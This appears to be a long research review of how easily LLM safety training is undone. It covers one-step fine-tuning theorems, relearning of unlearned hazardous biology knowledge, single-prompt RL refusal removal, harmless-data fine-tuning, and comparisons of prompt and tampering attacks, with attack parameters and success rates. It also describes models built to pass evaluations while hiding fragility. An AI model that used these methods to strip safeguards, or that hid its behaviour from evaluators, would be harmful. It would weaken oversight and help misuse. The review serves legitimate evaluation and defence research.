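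It follows that no test based on inputs and outputs can certify how a model will behave after an update. The original network and the rewritten version answer every prompt identically, so any such test must give both the same result, however many prompts it uses. If one stays safe after the update and the other does not, that result is wrong for one of them.

A second theorem concerns how much a model can hide. In a short summary of the work, Bakman and colleagues say that a single update to a model with a hidden layer of width h can produce up to h − 1 forbidden input–output pairs at once. They checked the trend on Llama-3.2-3B with LoRA adapters of rank 2 to 16 by counting how many random strings the model could conceal and then reveal after one step. A string counted only if the model gave it a probability of at most 0.1 before the step and at least 0.9 after. The number that qualified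 rose roughly in line with the rank.

### How far the theorem reaches

The lopsided example is only dangerous at some step sizes. With a step size of 0.01 instead of 0.1, the weights (10, 0.1) become (10.001, 0.2) and the output is 2.0002, almost exactly on target. The balanced model hardly moves and outputs 1.02. A model's fragility therefore depends on the update rule as well as the model itself.

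The paper's definition of robustness does not take this into account. A model counts as robust only if it stays safe after one step of any size. This is so strict that both models in the two-weight example would fail if 11.011 were a forbidden output, because even the balanced model reaches it with a step size of about 2.32. Bakman and colleagues defend the definition by arguing that a large step may make a model less useful but should not teach it behaviour that it previously avoided. This is plausible for a language model, since a very large update usually makes it produce nonsense rather than fluent instructions, but the Dolly result on Mistral is a reason not to take it for granted.

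The strict definition doesn't matter much for the main conclusion, because the proof fixes one step size in advance and builds the failure at that size. If the definition covered only the step sizes that people use in practice, the examiner would still face two models that give identical answers but behave differently after the gradient step.

A more serious gap lies between the theorem and real language models. The proof replaces the network with a simpler approximation, then updates only the last two layers under a squared loss. Language model training updates all or many layers under a different loss. The paper argues that the construction extends to other losses, and the freedom it relies on, to change a model's gradients without changing its outputs, does exist in practice. LoRA multiplies two matrices directly, so replacing BA with (BM)(M⁻¹A) for any invertible M gives the same output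 but different gradients.

The fragile models in the experiments, however, came from training, not from the construction, and their answers differ from those of the ordinary models, as their different scores before the update show. A thorough enough test might therefore distinguish them. Bakman and colleagues concede this but reply that a deceptive developer could train the model to pass any fixed benchmark. That seems right for public benchmarks but less obviously so when an examiner keeps the questions secret. The fragile models did, however, pass on test questions that their training had not included.

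The theorem also does not show that ordinary safety training produces such models, and *LLM Misalignment Can be One Gradient Step Away* calls it unlikely that models this fragile would arise in benign training. The results for the ordinary Llama and Mistral models give some support to that view, at least for small harmless steps.

The formula for a small update from the worked example on Llama-2 suggests why. Under plain gradient descent, one step can change the log-odds gap between refusing and complying by at most about

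α · |∇m| · |g|

where |∇m| is the length of the gap's gradient and |g| the length of the training gradient. With α at 10⁻⁴, closing the invented gap of 3.47 would take a product of nearly 35,000, for instance two gradients that each have a length of 186 and point in exactly the right directions. In the two-weight model, the corresponding product is 2 for the balanced weights and about 100 for the lopsided ones. A fragile model is one in which harmless data produces a gradient that is both large enough and well enough aimed.

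An examiner with access to the weights would spot the lopsided model at once, because its loss gradient is about seven times as long as the balanced model's. Bakman and colleagues conclude that certification has to take in the weights, the update rule or the behaviour after an update. Testing behaviour after an update is the most practical option. An examiner can copy the model, apply the kinds of update that users are likely to make, and run the safety tests again. That still covers only the updates tried, and a gradient check might miss a model whose weakness is hidden in a subtler way than by very uneven weights.

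### Knowledge that comes back after one step

One step can also bring back knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct to remove hazardous biology knowledge. On WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores about 25%, the original model scored 70%, and the best version from each method scored between 24% and 32%.

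They then fine-tuned those versions. The shortest attack was a single gradient step on all the weights, with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ and one batch of 64 texts from a set of non-hazardous biology writing. It raised the WMDP-Bio score by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight methods.

Suppose a model can answer a share k of the questions without guessing and picks at random among four options on the rest. Its score is then k + (1 − k)/4. By this formula, k was 60% for the original model, which scored 70%, and about 1% for a version that scored 26% after unlearning. A gain of 25 points in one step would raise that version's k to about 35%, recovering more than half of the lost knowledge. These shares are only rough estimates, because real models also make educated guesses.

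A model could not have learned a third of the answers to a hazardous-biology test from 64 passages of harmless biology. Most likely, the facts had stayed in the weights, unlearning had blocked the model's access to them, and one gradient step on the biology passages was enough to restore it.

Longer runs recovered more. Che and colleagues report that every method that left the model generally useful lost more than 30 points of its apparent unlearning. They give 16 gradient steps as the upper limit for reversing it, but three of their listed runs on biology text took 25 or 50 steps. This discrepancy doesn't affect the one-step result. The exception was TAR, which trains the model against simulated fine-tuning attacks. The strongest tampering attack raised the TAR model's score from 28% to only 36%, but the model wrote so poorly that its resistance was of little use.

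Poor general ability can also distort the measurement in the opposite direction. If unlearning has damaged a model's general ability, a little ordinary training may restore it, which will also raise the model's score on the hazardous test. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports a case in which Zephyr-7B-β's general accuracy had fallen to 26% after unlearning. Relearning raised it to 55% and the score on the unlearned material by 17 points, so much of the apparent relearning was recovery of general ability.

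That explanation doesn't work for most of the models that Che and colleagues tested. Six of the eight unlearned versions scored between 59% and 63% on a broad test of general knowledge, compared with 64% for the original. TAR, one of the other two, never gained 25 points under any attack, so it wasn't among the six models that jumped after one step. At least five of those six therefore scored close to the original on general knowledge before they were attacked.

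Other work supports the idea that unlearning often hides knowledge rather than erasing it. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) found that fine-tuning on a small number of related samples fully restored forgotten knowledge. Biology samples also restored knowledge of cybersecurity, and vice versa, which is hard to explain if fine-tuning was teaching the model the facts again.

*Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) reports a more controlled version, in which researchers edit a model to suppress one known secret. Training on the secret itself brought it back in one to three steps, depending on which part of the model they had edited. The paper concludes that a secret which returns in one step "was not removed". The quick return alone is weak evidence for this, because the model might have learned the secret again. But a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations, could still detect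 the secret perfectly in the edited model before any retraining.

Training on related text doesn't always work. In the same experiment, when the training data covered the same subject but never included the secret, the edited model's probability for the secret stayed below 0.3% for 50 steps. A single memorised string may be harder to recover by training on related text than a body of connected facts is.

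Step size matters here too. *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (2025) ran its relearning attack at learning rates of 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶. At the lower rate, the hazardous-biology scores hardly changed over the whole run. The paper suggests that providers of fine-tuning services could cap the learning rate as an extra defence. This might slow an attacker down, but it wouldn't limit the number of steps, and it offers no protection once the weights are public.

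### Why restored knowledge is not a lost refusal

The unlearning and Llama-2 experiments measure different things, so the unlearning result can't be used as the missing first point of the Llama-2 curve. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. For example, the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct was safety-trained and refused many harmful requests, yet it scored 70% on the hazardous-biology test, because multiple-choice questions rarely trigger a refusal and picking an answer doesn't require writing harmful text.

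An attack on refusals mainly has to change how answers begin, and that change is much the same for most requests. The unlearned models instead attempt the questions and get them wrong. To raise the score, the update must change the model's choice on hundreds of questions, each time to whichever option is correct.

That sounds like the harder task, so it is surprising that one step achieves so much of it. This could happen if each unlearning method works through a single broad disruption that biology text triggers. Reversing that disruption would restore all the blocked facts together. On this reading, unlearning and refusal training share a weakness because both add a thin layer of control over abilities that remain intact. The evidence is still indirect, because a jump in test scores does not show what changed inside the model.

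*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) makes a related distinction within safety-trained models. It treats refusal as possibly a surface-level behaviour and looks separately for the mechanism that produces harmful content once the model no longer refuses. If the two are separate, an update could disable refusal without changing the quality of the harmful answer, or the reverse. A one-step result for knowledge therefore cannot be treated as a one-step result for refusals, even if the headline numbers are similar.

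### A harmful step on an ordinary model

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that applies exactly one update, computed from harmful examples, to a normally trained chat model and then measures both its harmful-response rate and its general ability. Qi and colleagues reported 22.4% harmful answers from Llama-2 after two steps, so one step under their settings probably produced no more than that. Che and colleagues attacked nine Llama-3-8B models, eight of them trained to refuse, and their shortest run took two steps on 16 harmful examples.

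The closest work is *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* (2026). In test-time training, a system briefly updates its weights on the prompt it has just received, then answers with the updated model. The paper studies attackers who exploit that update with a single prompt. This makes very short training a realistic concern, because the attacker needs neither a dataset nor a fine-tuning service. Unlike in an ordinary fine-tuning attack, however, the system's designer chooses the update rule and discards the new weights afterwards.

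The size of a single harmful step largely determines whether it could have the same effect as six. Six Adam steps at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ move each weight by at most about 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, and a single step at a learning rate of 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ covers the same distance. However, the single step uses only the first gradient, so it can't adjust its direction along the way as the six-step attack can by recomputing the gradient after every step.

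Under the approximation for small updates, making a step six times as long also makes its intended effect six times as large, but the leading error term grows with the square of the length, so it becomes 36 times as large. Some of that error would fall on behaviour unrelated to refusals. A step big enough to flip most refusals might also garble the model's answers, as apparently happened to Mistral after the harmless Alpaca step at 10⁻³, or it might not, since the change needed at the start of an answer is small. The harmful-response rate alone would not be enough to determine which had happened, because a judge may score a garbled answer as safe.

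## How little training data is needed, harmful or harmless

Microsoft researchers weakened refusals by training on a single prompt, and other teams have done so with harmless data. Either result is easy to mistake for evidence that refusals collapse after one gradient step.

### One prompt is not one step

In *GRP-Obliteration*, Russinovich, Cai and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning on a single prompt to weaken the refusals of 15 open models with 7 to 20 billion weights. The prompt asked for something harmful but fairly mild, and it came without an answer for the model to imitate. Instead, the model wrote several answers, a second model scored them, and an update made the higher-scoring answers more likely. This cycle then repeated with the updated model. Developers use the same technique to make models safer, but the researchers weakened refusals by changing which answers earned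 high scores.

Each cycle here produced new answers, whereas supervised fine-tuning on one example repeats the same text. At eight answers per cycle, ten cycles would give the model 80 answers to learn from, all to the same prompt.

The paper gives the length of training in passes, typically one to ten, but not the number of updates. The researchers copied the prompt across several processors, so converting passes into gradient steps would require the number of copies and the batch size. For some models, one pass may have been a single update. But Microsoft's blog post on the work describes a gradual shift as the process repeats, so the result is not evidence that a single step undoes a model's refusals. The researchers also tuned the learning rate for each model family. An attacker who had to find those rates would need more updates in total than the final run took.

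The table gives results before and after training on the single prompt. AdvBench figures are harmful-response rates, as judged by Llama-Guard. The last column gives scores on a test of following detailed instructions. The bottom row averages the paper's figures for all 15 models.

| Model | AdvBench | StrongREJECT score | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.2% → 93.7% | 0.00 → 0.46 | 68.8% → 56.2% |
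| Gemma-2-9B | 0.6% → 89.0% | 0.01 → 0.55 | 55.6% → 55.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.0% → 95.0% | 0.02 → 0.72 | 74.9% → 73.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 3.1% → 97.1% | 0.12 → 0.64 | 81.0% → 71.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B | 55.2% → 81.5% | 0.36 → 0.52 | 54.9% → 54.3% |
| Average of 15 models | 12.2% → 88.7% | 0.14 → 0.59 | 62.5% → 54.2% |

Every model ended with a harmful-response rate above 78% on AdvBench, but the three DeepSeek models in the study already gave harmful answers to between 36% and 55% of the prompts before the attack. The StrongREJECT scores rose less than the harmful-response rates. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, went from giving almost no harmful answers to giving them for 94% of prompts, yet its StrongREJECT score reached only 0.46. The two benchmarks use different prompts and judges, but the gap suggests that many of the new answers were not very specific or convincing.

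Russinovich and colleagues conclude that the attack largely preserves a model's usefulness. This holds for general knowledge, where the average score on a broad multiple-choice test rose from 66.0% to 67.9%. Instruction following suffered more, and the score of one of the DeepSeek models on an instruction-following test fell from 58.6% to 25.0%.

### Why one prompt affects every category

The attack weakened refusals far beyond the subject of the prompt. On Sorry-Bench, which sorts harmful requests into 44 categories, GPT-OSS-20B's harmful-response rate rose from 13% to 93%. Before the attack, the model gave no harmful answers in 25 of the categories. Afterwards, the lowest rate in any category was 60%. The rates for individual categories are rough because each has only about ten prompts, but the overall increase is clear.

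Training on one prompt probably weakened a refusal mechanism that many requests share, since a single prompt could hardly have taught the model about 44 kinds of harm. A larger training set added little. When Russinovich and colleagues trained on a held-out part of AdvBench, the product of harmful-response rate and retained ability averaged 81% across the models, compared with 79% for the single prompt.

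The same method worked less broadly on an image generator. After training on 200 prompts for sexual images, a safety-trained version of Stable Diffusion produced harmful images for nearly 90% of test prompts in that category, up from 56%. The increases for violent and disturbing images were smaller and less consistent. The researchers suggest that a language model already has the abilities that refusals hold back, while an image model may have to learn some of the content. If so, harmful output spreading across categories would suggest that the safety training had removed little.

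The attack also lowered Gemma-3-12B's ratings of how harmful requests were. On a scale from 0 to 9, its average rating for 100 requests fell from 7.97 to 5.96, and 93% of the requests received a lower rating. This is compatible with the finding by Lee and colleagues that fine-tuned models still distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones internally, because a model that lowered every rating by about two points could still rank a dangerous request above an innocent one.

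### Twenty-five steps on harmless data

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, 25 gradient steps on 100 harmless examples raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's harmful-response rate on HEx-PHI from 6.2% to 75.4%. The researchers made five passes over examples from Alpaca in batches of 20, updating all the weights at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵. The same training raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's rate from 7.3% to 63.6%. Examples from Dolly had similar effects.

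Additional safety training beforehand gave little protection. The researchers trained one version of the Llama model on 256 more refusals and another on about 10,000. Neither then gave any harmful answers on the benchmark, but after the same 25 steps their rates of harmful answers were 85.7% and 59.6%, respectively, so a perfect safety score evidently did not show how long the refusals would last.

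The training runs were fairly harsh. The original Llama model's score on a four-option test of general knowledge fell from 68.6% to 55.0%. After correcting for guessing, the share of questions it could answer fell from about 58% to 40%, a loss of almost a third. Some of its lost refusals may therefore reflect general damage. Qwen is the better example of a specific loss of safety, because its knowledge score fell only from 74.3% to 69.7%.

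The training method mattered as much as the data. After about 20 steps of LoRA training on the same number of Alpaca examples, the Llama model's harmful-response rate was 2.4%, lower than before training. With 5,000 examples, the rate rose to 44.8%, so LoRA seems to have delayed the damage without preventing it.

*Attack via Overfitting* (Xie, Song and Luo, 2025) reports an average harmful-response rate of 94.8% across ten models after fine-tuning on only ten harmless examples. With ordinary training on such examples, however, Llama-2's rate was 4.4%. Li and colleagues also found that harmless samples can weaken refusals, but the success of fine-tuning attacks varied greatly between models.

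### Five explanations

Training a model on harmful answers directly teaches it not to refuse. It is less obvious why training on harmless data can also weaken refusals, and researchers have proposed several explanations that lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | Proposed cause | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Pull back | Safety training changed the model much less than earlier training did, so further training returns it towards its earlier behaviour | Different harmless datasets move the model in a similar direction, and blocking that direction protects refusals |
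| Outlier examples | A few harmless examples change the weights much as harmful ones would | Removing those few prevents most of the damage |
| Overfitting | The model fits a narrow set of examples too closely | Narrow data does more damage than varied data |
| Similarity | The task data resembles the data used for safety training | Safety training on data unlike the task lasts longer |
| Learned compliance | The model learns to answer prompts that it used to refuse | Harmless data does serious damage only if the model initially refuses it |

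More than one of these can be true, and a cause that makes the damage worse need not be the one that starts it.

### A pull towards earlier behaviour

Pre-training uses far more data than safety training. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) describes an "elasticity" effect in which this imbalance makes a model return quickly to its earlier behaviour once fine-tuning begins. On this account, even fine-tuning on mathematics problems could weaken refusals, because the change comes from the model's pre-training and not from the new task.

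Poppi and Lukas (2026), in *A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion*, looked for such a pull in a model's internal activations. They defined a reversion direction, which points from the safety-trained model back towards a reference point for its earlier training. They then measured how closely the drift during harmless fine-tuning followed that direction. Their measure was the cosine

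cos(d, v) = (d · v) / (|d| · |v|)

where d is the drift in the activations and v is the reversion direction. A cosine of 1 means that the two point the same way, and 0 means that they are at right angles.

The cosine between the drift and the reversion direction was 0.429 after the first update and 0.647 by step 20. Squaring these values gives the share of the squared drift that lies along that direction, 18% and 42% respectively. Most of the movement was therefore in other directions, but the overlap was still far above chance. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, for example, the cosine between two random directions typically has a magnitude of about 0.016.

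Random directions are a weak baseline, however. A model's activations usually vary much more in some directions than in others, so two unrelated changes can overlap because both follow the directions of greatest variation. Comparing the drift with another direction taken from the model's activations would be a harder test.

The intervention is better evidence. When Poppi and Lukas blocked movement along the reversion direction, harmfulness after fine-tuning fell from 19.0% (±4 percentage points) to 8.5% (±1.5), with little loss on the task. The difference is probably real, but part of it may have come from the model moving somewhat away from its earlier state, and not only from stopping the drift back. At step 100 the cosine was −0.211, compared with 0.648 without blocking. Poppi and Lukas do not claim to have found the only direction that matters for safety.

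A cosine measures the direction of a change, not its size, so the overlap after the first update doesn't mean that one harmless step removes refusals. Consistent with this, Bakman and colleagues found that one small step on harmless data barely changed an ordinary Llama model's safety. Harmless training may begin to weaken refusals at the first step but take many steps to have a visible effect.

A pull back could also work through curvature, even when the new task does not directly oppose safety training. For a small weight change Δθ, the loss on the safety-trained behaviour changes by approximately

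ΔL ≈ g · Δθ + ½ Δθᵀ H Δθ

where g is the gradient of that loss and H is the matrix of its second derivatives. The first term is zero if the update is at right angles to the gradient. The second can still raise the loss if the surface curves upwards in that direction.

*A loss curvature account of fine-tuning fragility* (2026) measured both terms in Pythia-70M, a very small language model, as it was retrained on pre-training data after fine-tuning. The second term mattered more when the fine-tuning data was more concentrated, and the curvature was greatest along the path the model took back. This would help explain why mixing pre-training data into fine-tuning makes the new behaviour last longer. But training on pre-training data is the most direct way to bring back old behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show that a harmless new task would take the model along the same path.

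There is separate evidence that the old behaviour can be recovered. *Representational Inertia* (2026) reports that replacing a fine-tuned model's activations at a middle layer with those of its predecessor can reverse the trained behaviour, even though the later layers keep their fine-tuned weights. The study by Poppi and Lukas more directly addresses whether ordinary training tends to restore those activations.

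### Are a few bad examples responsible?

Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Benign Samples Matter!*, propose that the damage comes disproportionately from outliers, which are examples that look harmless but lie outside the range of data that a safety-trained model treats as safe. Training on them may push the model's weights towards harmful behaviour. If so, a provider could remove the outliers and fine-tune on the rest.

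*When Safety Routing Breaks* used two published methods to rank Alpaca examples by how much their gradients conflicted with safety, then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on either the 100 least conflicting examples or 100 random ones. The random examples gave a harmful-response rate of 76.2%, while the least conflicting ones gave 52.7% under one ranking method and 66.7% under the other. For the version with about 10,000 extra refusals, the second method's least conflicting examples gave a higher rate than random ones, 70.6% against 63.4%.

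Outliers can therefore make the damage worse, but most of it remains without them. The test depends on how well the rankings identify dangerous examples, so a better ranking might leave less damage.

*GradShield* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) ranks training examples using a safety score that is almost the same as the log-odds gap in the worked example on Llama-2. The score is the logit for "I" minus the logit for "Sure" at the start of the answer to a harmful request. For each training example, the method multiplies the gradient that drives the update by the gradient of the safety score. A large positive product means that a small training step on the example would lower this score and make a refusal less likely.

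Removing the examples with the highest products kept harmful-response rates below 6%. This is a strong result for screening, but the researchers tested it on datasets that mixed ordinary tasks with harmful data. Finding harmful examples in such a mixture is easier than explaining why a dataset with no harmful examples still weakens refusals.

### Narrow data and similar data

In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) offer evidence that both overfitting and similarity to harmful data can weaken refusals. They grouped harmless examples by how similar their internal representations were in Llama-2-7B-Chat, then fine-tuned the model on 100 examples from one group. The harmful-response rate rose from zero to 56.3% with examples from Alpaca and 68.7% with examples from Dolly. When they chose the 100 examples that most resembled harmful data,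 the rates were 40.7% and 52.3%. Fine-tuning on openly harmful examples produced a rate of 75.0%.

Narrow data was therefore more damaging than data chosen for its resemblance to harm, which is hard to explain by outliers alone. Hsiung and colleagues attribute the difference to overfitting. But data doesn't have to be narrow to cause damage, since 100 random Alpaca examples did at least as much damage to the newer Llama model. A larger and more varied sample of 5,000 examples didn't protect that model either. Its harmful-response rate was 71.2%, only slightly lower than with 100 examples. The larger run also took many more steps, which may have cancelled out any benefit from the variety.

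To test the effect of similarity, Hsiung and colleagues safety-trained their own models from the Llama-2-7B base. They used the same general instruction data each time but varied the safety examples, choosing those most similar to a later fine-tuning task, those least similar, or a random set. After fine-tuning, the models with the most similar safety data had harmful-response rates up to 10.33% higher than those with the least similar. This is the predicted direction, but the effect is too small to explain most of a 60- or 70-point collapse.

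A lack of variety in the safety data may also explain some of the apparent effect of similarity. Safety examples chosen for their similarity to one task are likely to be less varied overall, and Huang and colleagues found that models trained on uniform refusals lose their safety faster.

### Learning to answer instead of refuse

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, argue that the content of the training data matters less than the change in behavior it produces. Safety-trained models sometimes refuse harmless prompts. Fine-tuning a model to answer those prompts teaches it the same switch from refusal to compliance that harmful fine-tuning does, and the model may then apply that switch to harmful requests.

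They found that training on harmless prompts undid the model's refusals only if the model initially refused those prompts often enough and had no easy way of telling them apart from others. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct initially refused 91% of the prompts in one harmless dataset and 94% in another. After 300 gradient steps, its harmful-response rate on AdvBench was 69% with the first dataset but only 5% with the second. The prompts in the second dataset shared a simple surface feature, so the model could learn to answer those and keep its other refusals. A third dataset had no such feature, but the model initially refused only 33% of its prompts, and the harmful-response rate after training was 11%.

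Both conditions fit Ren and Sutherland's formula. An initial refusal makes the training error large, and the absence of a shortcut makes the update more likely to carry over to harmful requests.

The comparison used one training run per dataset, so small differences between the figures mean little, but the gap between 69% and 5% is unlikely to be noise. It measured the harmful-response rate by searching for refusal phrases, a method that tends to overstate harm.

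This explanation works less well for ordinary harmless data. A chat model rarely refuses everyday instructions like those in Alpaca, so learning to answer them should leave its refusals mostly intact. Wang, Hu and colleagues did find that earlier harmless datasets caused comparatively modest damage in their setting, and that some of those datasets contained examples flagged by content moderation. But the 25-step run on Alpaca in *When Safety Routing Breaks* caused severe damage. Its more aggressive training may partly explain this, since the same amount of data had almost no effect with LoRA.

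That paper has its own account of what goes wrong, in which harmless training disturbs the final stage of processing that turns a recognised harmful request into a refusal. The researchers measured how sensitive a refusal's log-probability was to changes in the weights, using the largest eigenvalue of

F = (1/N) Σ gᵢgᵢᵀ

where each gᵢ is the gradient of the log-probability of one refusal. After the 100 harmless examples, this sensitivity had risen 11.2-fold in part of the last layer. For correct answers to science questions, the rise was only 1.2-fold.

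The rise in sensitivity could be either a cause or a result of the lost refusals. Improbable tokens produce larger gradients than probable ones, so a model would become more sensitive on refusals simply because it had stopped refusing. This can't be the full explanation, because sensitivity fell in the middle layers. Copying in the safe model's activations after the last layer also restored 96.9% of the model's original preference for refusing. But the model does almost no computation between that point and choosing the first word, so the copy would restore most of the preference wherever the damage had occurred.

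Prefilling answers with a short apology provides more convincing evidence. It cut the harmful-response rate of the version with about 10,000 extra refusals from 59.6% to 2.1%, so harmless training had mainly changed how that model's answers began. In the version with 256 extra refusals, the rate with the apology was 34.9%, so much of the damage remained even after the model had begun to refuse.

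## Prompt attacks and fine-tuning attacks tested on the same models

Papers on prompt attacks and papers on fine-tuning attacks usually use different models, questions and scoring methods, so their harmful-response rates are hard to compare. Che and colleagues ran both kinds of attack on the same 74 models. On 72 of them, fine-tuning worked at least as well as the best of five prompt attacks.

### Eleven attacks that had to work on any request

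Testing a model with harmful prompts shows only how it responds to those prompts. Another prompt might elicit worse behavior, and evaluators can't try them all, since there are far more 20-token strings than particles in the known universe. Engineers handle a similar problem by testing a building under heavier loads than they expect it to carry. Che and colleagues wanted an equivalent test for language models, using an attack stronger than any prompt users are likely to find.

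Of the 74 models, 65 had undergone unlearning to remove hazardous biology knowledge. For each of eight unlearning methods, the researchers saved eight versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct at regular intervals during training, and they added one model published by another team. The remaining nine were public models: Llama-3-8B-Instruct, seven variants with further refusal training, and an "uncensored" variant trained to answer everything.

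Five of the attacks changed only the prompt. GCG and AutoPrompt use a model's gradients to search for an effective string of tokens, while BEAST searches with the model's token probabilities. In PAIR, a second language model writes the prompt and keeps revising it. The fifth was a prompt written by hand.

The other six attacks tampered with the model itself. Two shifted its internal activations, one near the input and one at a deeper layer. One deleted the 15% of weights that seemed to matter least. The last three fine-tuned the model. One updated all its weights, another used LoRA, and the third used LoRA on harmless text unrelated to the target.

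Each attack had to work for any request. A prompt search, for instance, had to find a single string that could accompany every question. This requirement was needed because of WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology knowledge. A search tailored to one question could find text that makes the model answer "C", whether or not the relevant knowledge remains in the model. A single string can't do that for hundreds of questions with different answers, so if it raises the score, it has probably drawn out knowledge that the model still had.

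This rule puts prompt attacks at a disadvantage. PAIR normally rewrites one request until the model answers it, but here it had to produce one ending for all requests. Someone who wants a single answer doesn't need a universal prompt, so the study probably understates what prompts can do in practice. The prompt searches also had an advantage, because the researchers developed them on 64 questions from the same test. The fine-tuning attacks on unlearned models instead used biology papers as training data, or encyclopedia text in the harmless version.

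### How much each kind of attack recovered

The table gives WMDP-Bio scores for the best version from each unlearning method. Guessing would score about 25%.

| Unlearning method | Before attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% |
| Random misdirection (RMU) | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| RMU with adversarial training | 32% | 39% | 64% |
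| Representation noising | 29% | 30% | 65% |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |
| PullBack and project | 31% | 32% | 64% |

The best prompt attack raised the score by an average of 4.5 percentage points across the eight methods, and the best tampering attack raised it by 33.6. The better of two fine-tuning attacks, one that used LoRA and one that updated all the weights, matched or beat the best of the five prompt attacks on 64 of the 65 unlearned models.

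Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute then ran attacks that they kept hidden from the colleagues who had built the unlearned models. The fine-tuning attacks matched or beat these hidden attacks on 60 of the 65 models. Both counts are weaker evidence than they seem, because 64 of the models are snapshots from only eight training runs, and neighbouring snapshots probably respond to attacks in similar ways.

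For the nine models outside the unlearning experiment, the StrongREJECT grader measured how well attacks elicited harmful answers. Fine-tuning did at least as well as the best prompt attack on eight of them. The exception was the uncensored model, which had no refusals left to remove. Similarly, the original model in the table had undergone no unlearning, and prompts raised its biology score slightly more than tampering did. So fine-tuning's advantage seems to come from undoing suppression rather than adding ability.

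Che and colleagues also tested whether models vulnerable to prompt attacks were vulnerable to tampering. Among the unlearned models, prompt attacks tended to succeed on the same models as attacks that shifted activations, deleted weights or fine-tuned on harmless data. The refusal experiment had only nine models and showed no clear relationship between the success of tampering and that of the five prompt attacks. The success of tampering did correlate with that of a private multi-turn attack from the company Haize Labs, but tampering generally did no better than that attack.

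### Why fine-tuning does not give an upper bound

For a model M, let s(M, p) be the harm that prompt p produces. The worst case is

W(M) = max s(M, p), taken over all possible prompts p.

Every prompt an evaluator tries gives a lower bound on W(M), since the worst possible prompt is at least as bad as the worst one found. A safety guarantee needs an upper bound, a number F(M) that is certain to be at least as large as W(M). If a fine-tuning attack provided such a bound and it were low, no prompt could make the model do much harm.

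The experiments tested the much weaker condition that F(M) was at least as large as the result of the best prompt attack tried. A new prompt attack could still exceed F(M). The condition failed for one of the 65 models with the five public prompt attacks, and for five with the institute's private attacks. Che and colleagues call the fine-tuning results "conservative estimates", which was usually true for these models.

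The pattern isn't mathematically guaranteed either. A short fine-tuning run and a prompt change a model's behaviour in different ways, and neither can necessarily reproduce everything the other does. With enough training, an attacker could make a model behave as if it had been given a certain prompt, but the attacker would already have to know the prompt, and the fine-tuning attacks in the study ran for at most 50 steps. The inference is weakest for a model hardened specifically against fine-tuning, because a low F(M) might reflect only that hardening.

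All 74 models also derive from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so the pattern may not hold for larger models or other families. It doesn't carry over well between tests either. The amount of biology knowledge that tampering restored on WMDP-Bio poorly predicted the models' performance on the institute's own biology evaluation.

Fine-tuning attacks can still give an evaluator information that more prompts would not. Che and colleagues predicted the strongest prompt attack's success on unlearned models from the success of a few other attacks. Their predictions explained 5 to 10 percentage points more of the variation when the predictors included tampering attacks. Adding tampering attacks did not consistently improve predictions for the average prompt attack. Prompt attacks already predict each other well, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.97.

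### What the three components mean

The researchers also looked for common patterns in a table of 65 unlearned models by 11 attacks, in which each entry is the rise in the WMDP-Bio score. They first gave more weight to models on which unlearning had worked well. Their unlearning score is

(hazardous knowledge lost − general ability lost) / (original hazardous score − score from guessing)

For the best representation rerouting version, this is (0.44 − 0.01) / 0.45, or 0.96. For TAR, it is (0.42 − 0.38) / 0.45, or 0.09, because TAR damaged general ability almost as much as hazardous knowledge.

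They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of attacks along which the models differ most. Each component has an eigenvalue λ that measures how much variation it accounts for, and the share explained by the first three is

(λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃) / (λ₁ + … + λ₁₁) = 0.89

If the eleven attacks were unrelated and varied equally, the figure would be 3/11, or 27%. Che and colleagues take the result as a sign that the attacks exploit related mechanisms.

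The results of the five prompt attacks are so highly correlated that their five columns contain little more information than one. It is less clear how much prompt attacks and fine-tuning attacks overlap. The first component seems to separate the two fine-tuning attacks on relevant data from all the other attacks. The analysis used raw score rises, so attacks with large effects count for more of the total variation. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers say that the weaker correlations of tampering attacks suggest different mechanisms. A model's weakness to prompts could therefore be largely separate from its weakness to fine-tuning, even though three components explain most of the variation.

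In the refusal experiment, three components explained 96% of the variance. This is less surprising, because the differences between nine models can span at most eight dimensions, however many attacks are tested.

### Computing cost

A forward pass runs text through the model, and a backward pass computes gradients from the result. The table shows how many passes the researchers needed to develop each attack.

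| Attack | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 5,120–25,600 | 10–50 |
| AutoPrompt | 2,560–12,800 | 10–50 |
| PAIR | 1,920 | 0 |
| BEAST | 630 | 0 |
| Handwritten prompt | 0 | 0 |
| Shifted activations (each of two attacks) | 600 | 600 |
| Deleted weights | 224 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning (each of three attacks) | 1–16 | 1–16 |

GCG took at least 320 times as many forward passes as the longest fine-tuning run counted here. The comparison is rough, as Che and colleagues acknowledge, because the amount of text in a pass varied. For example, their single-step attack processed 64 texts at once, though counting each text separately still gives only 64 forward and 64 backward passes. The table leaves out their fine-tuning runs of 25 and 50 steps, but including them would not change the ranking against GCG.

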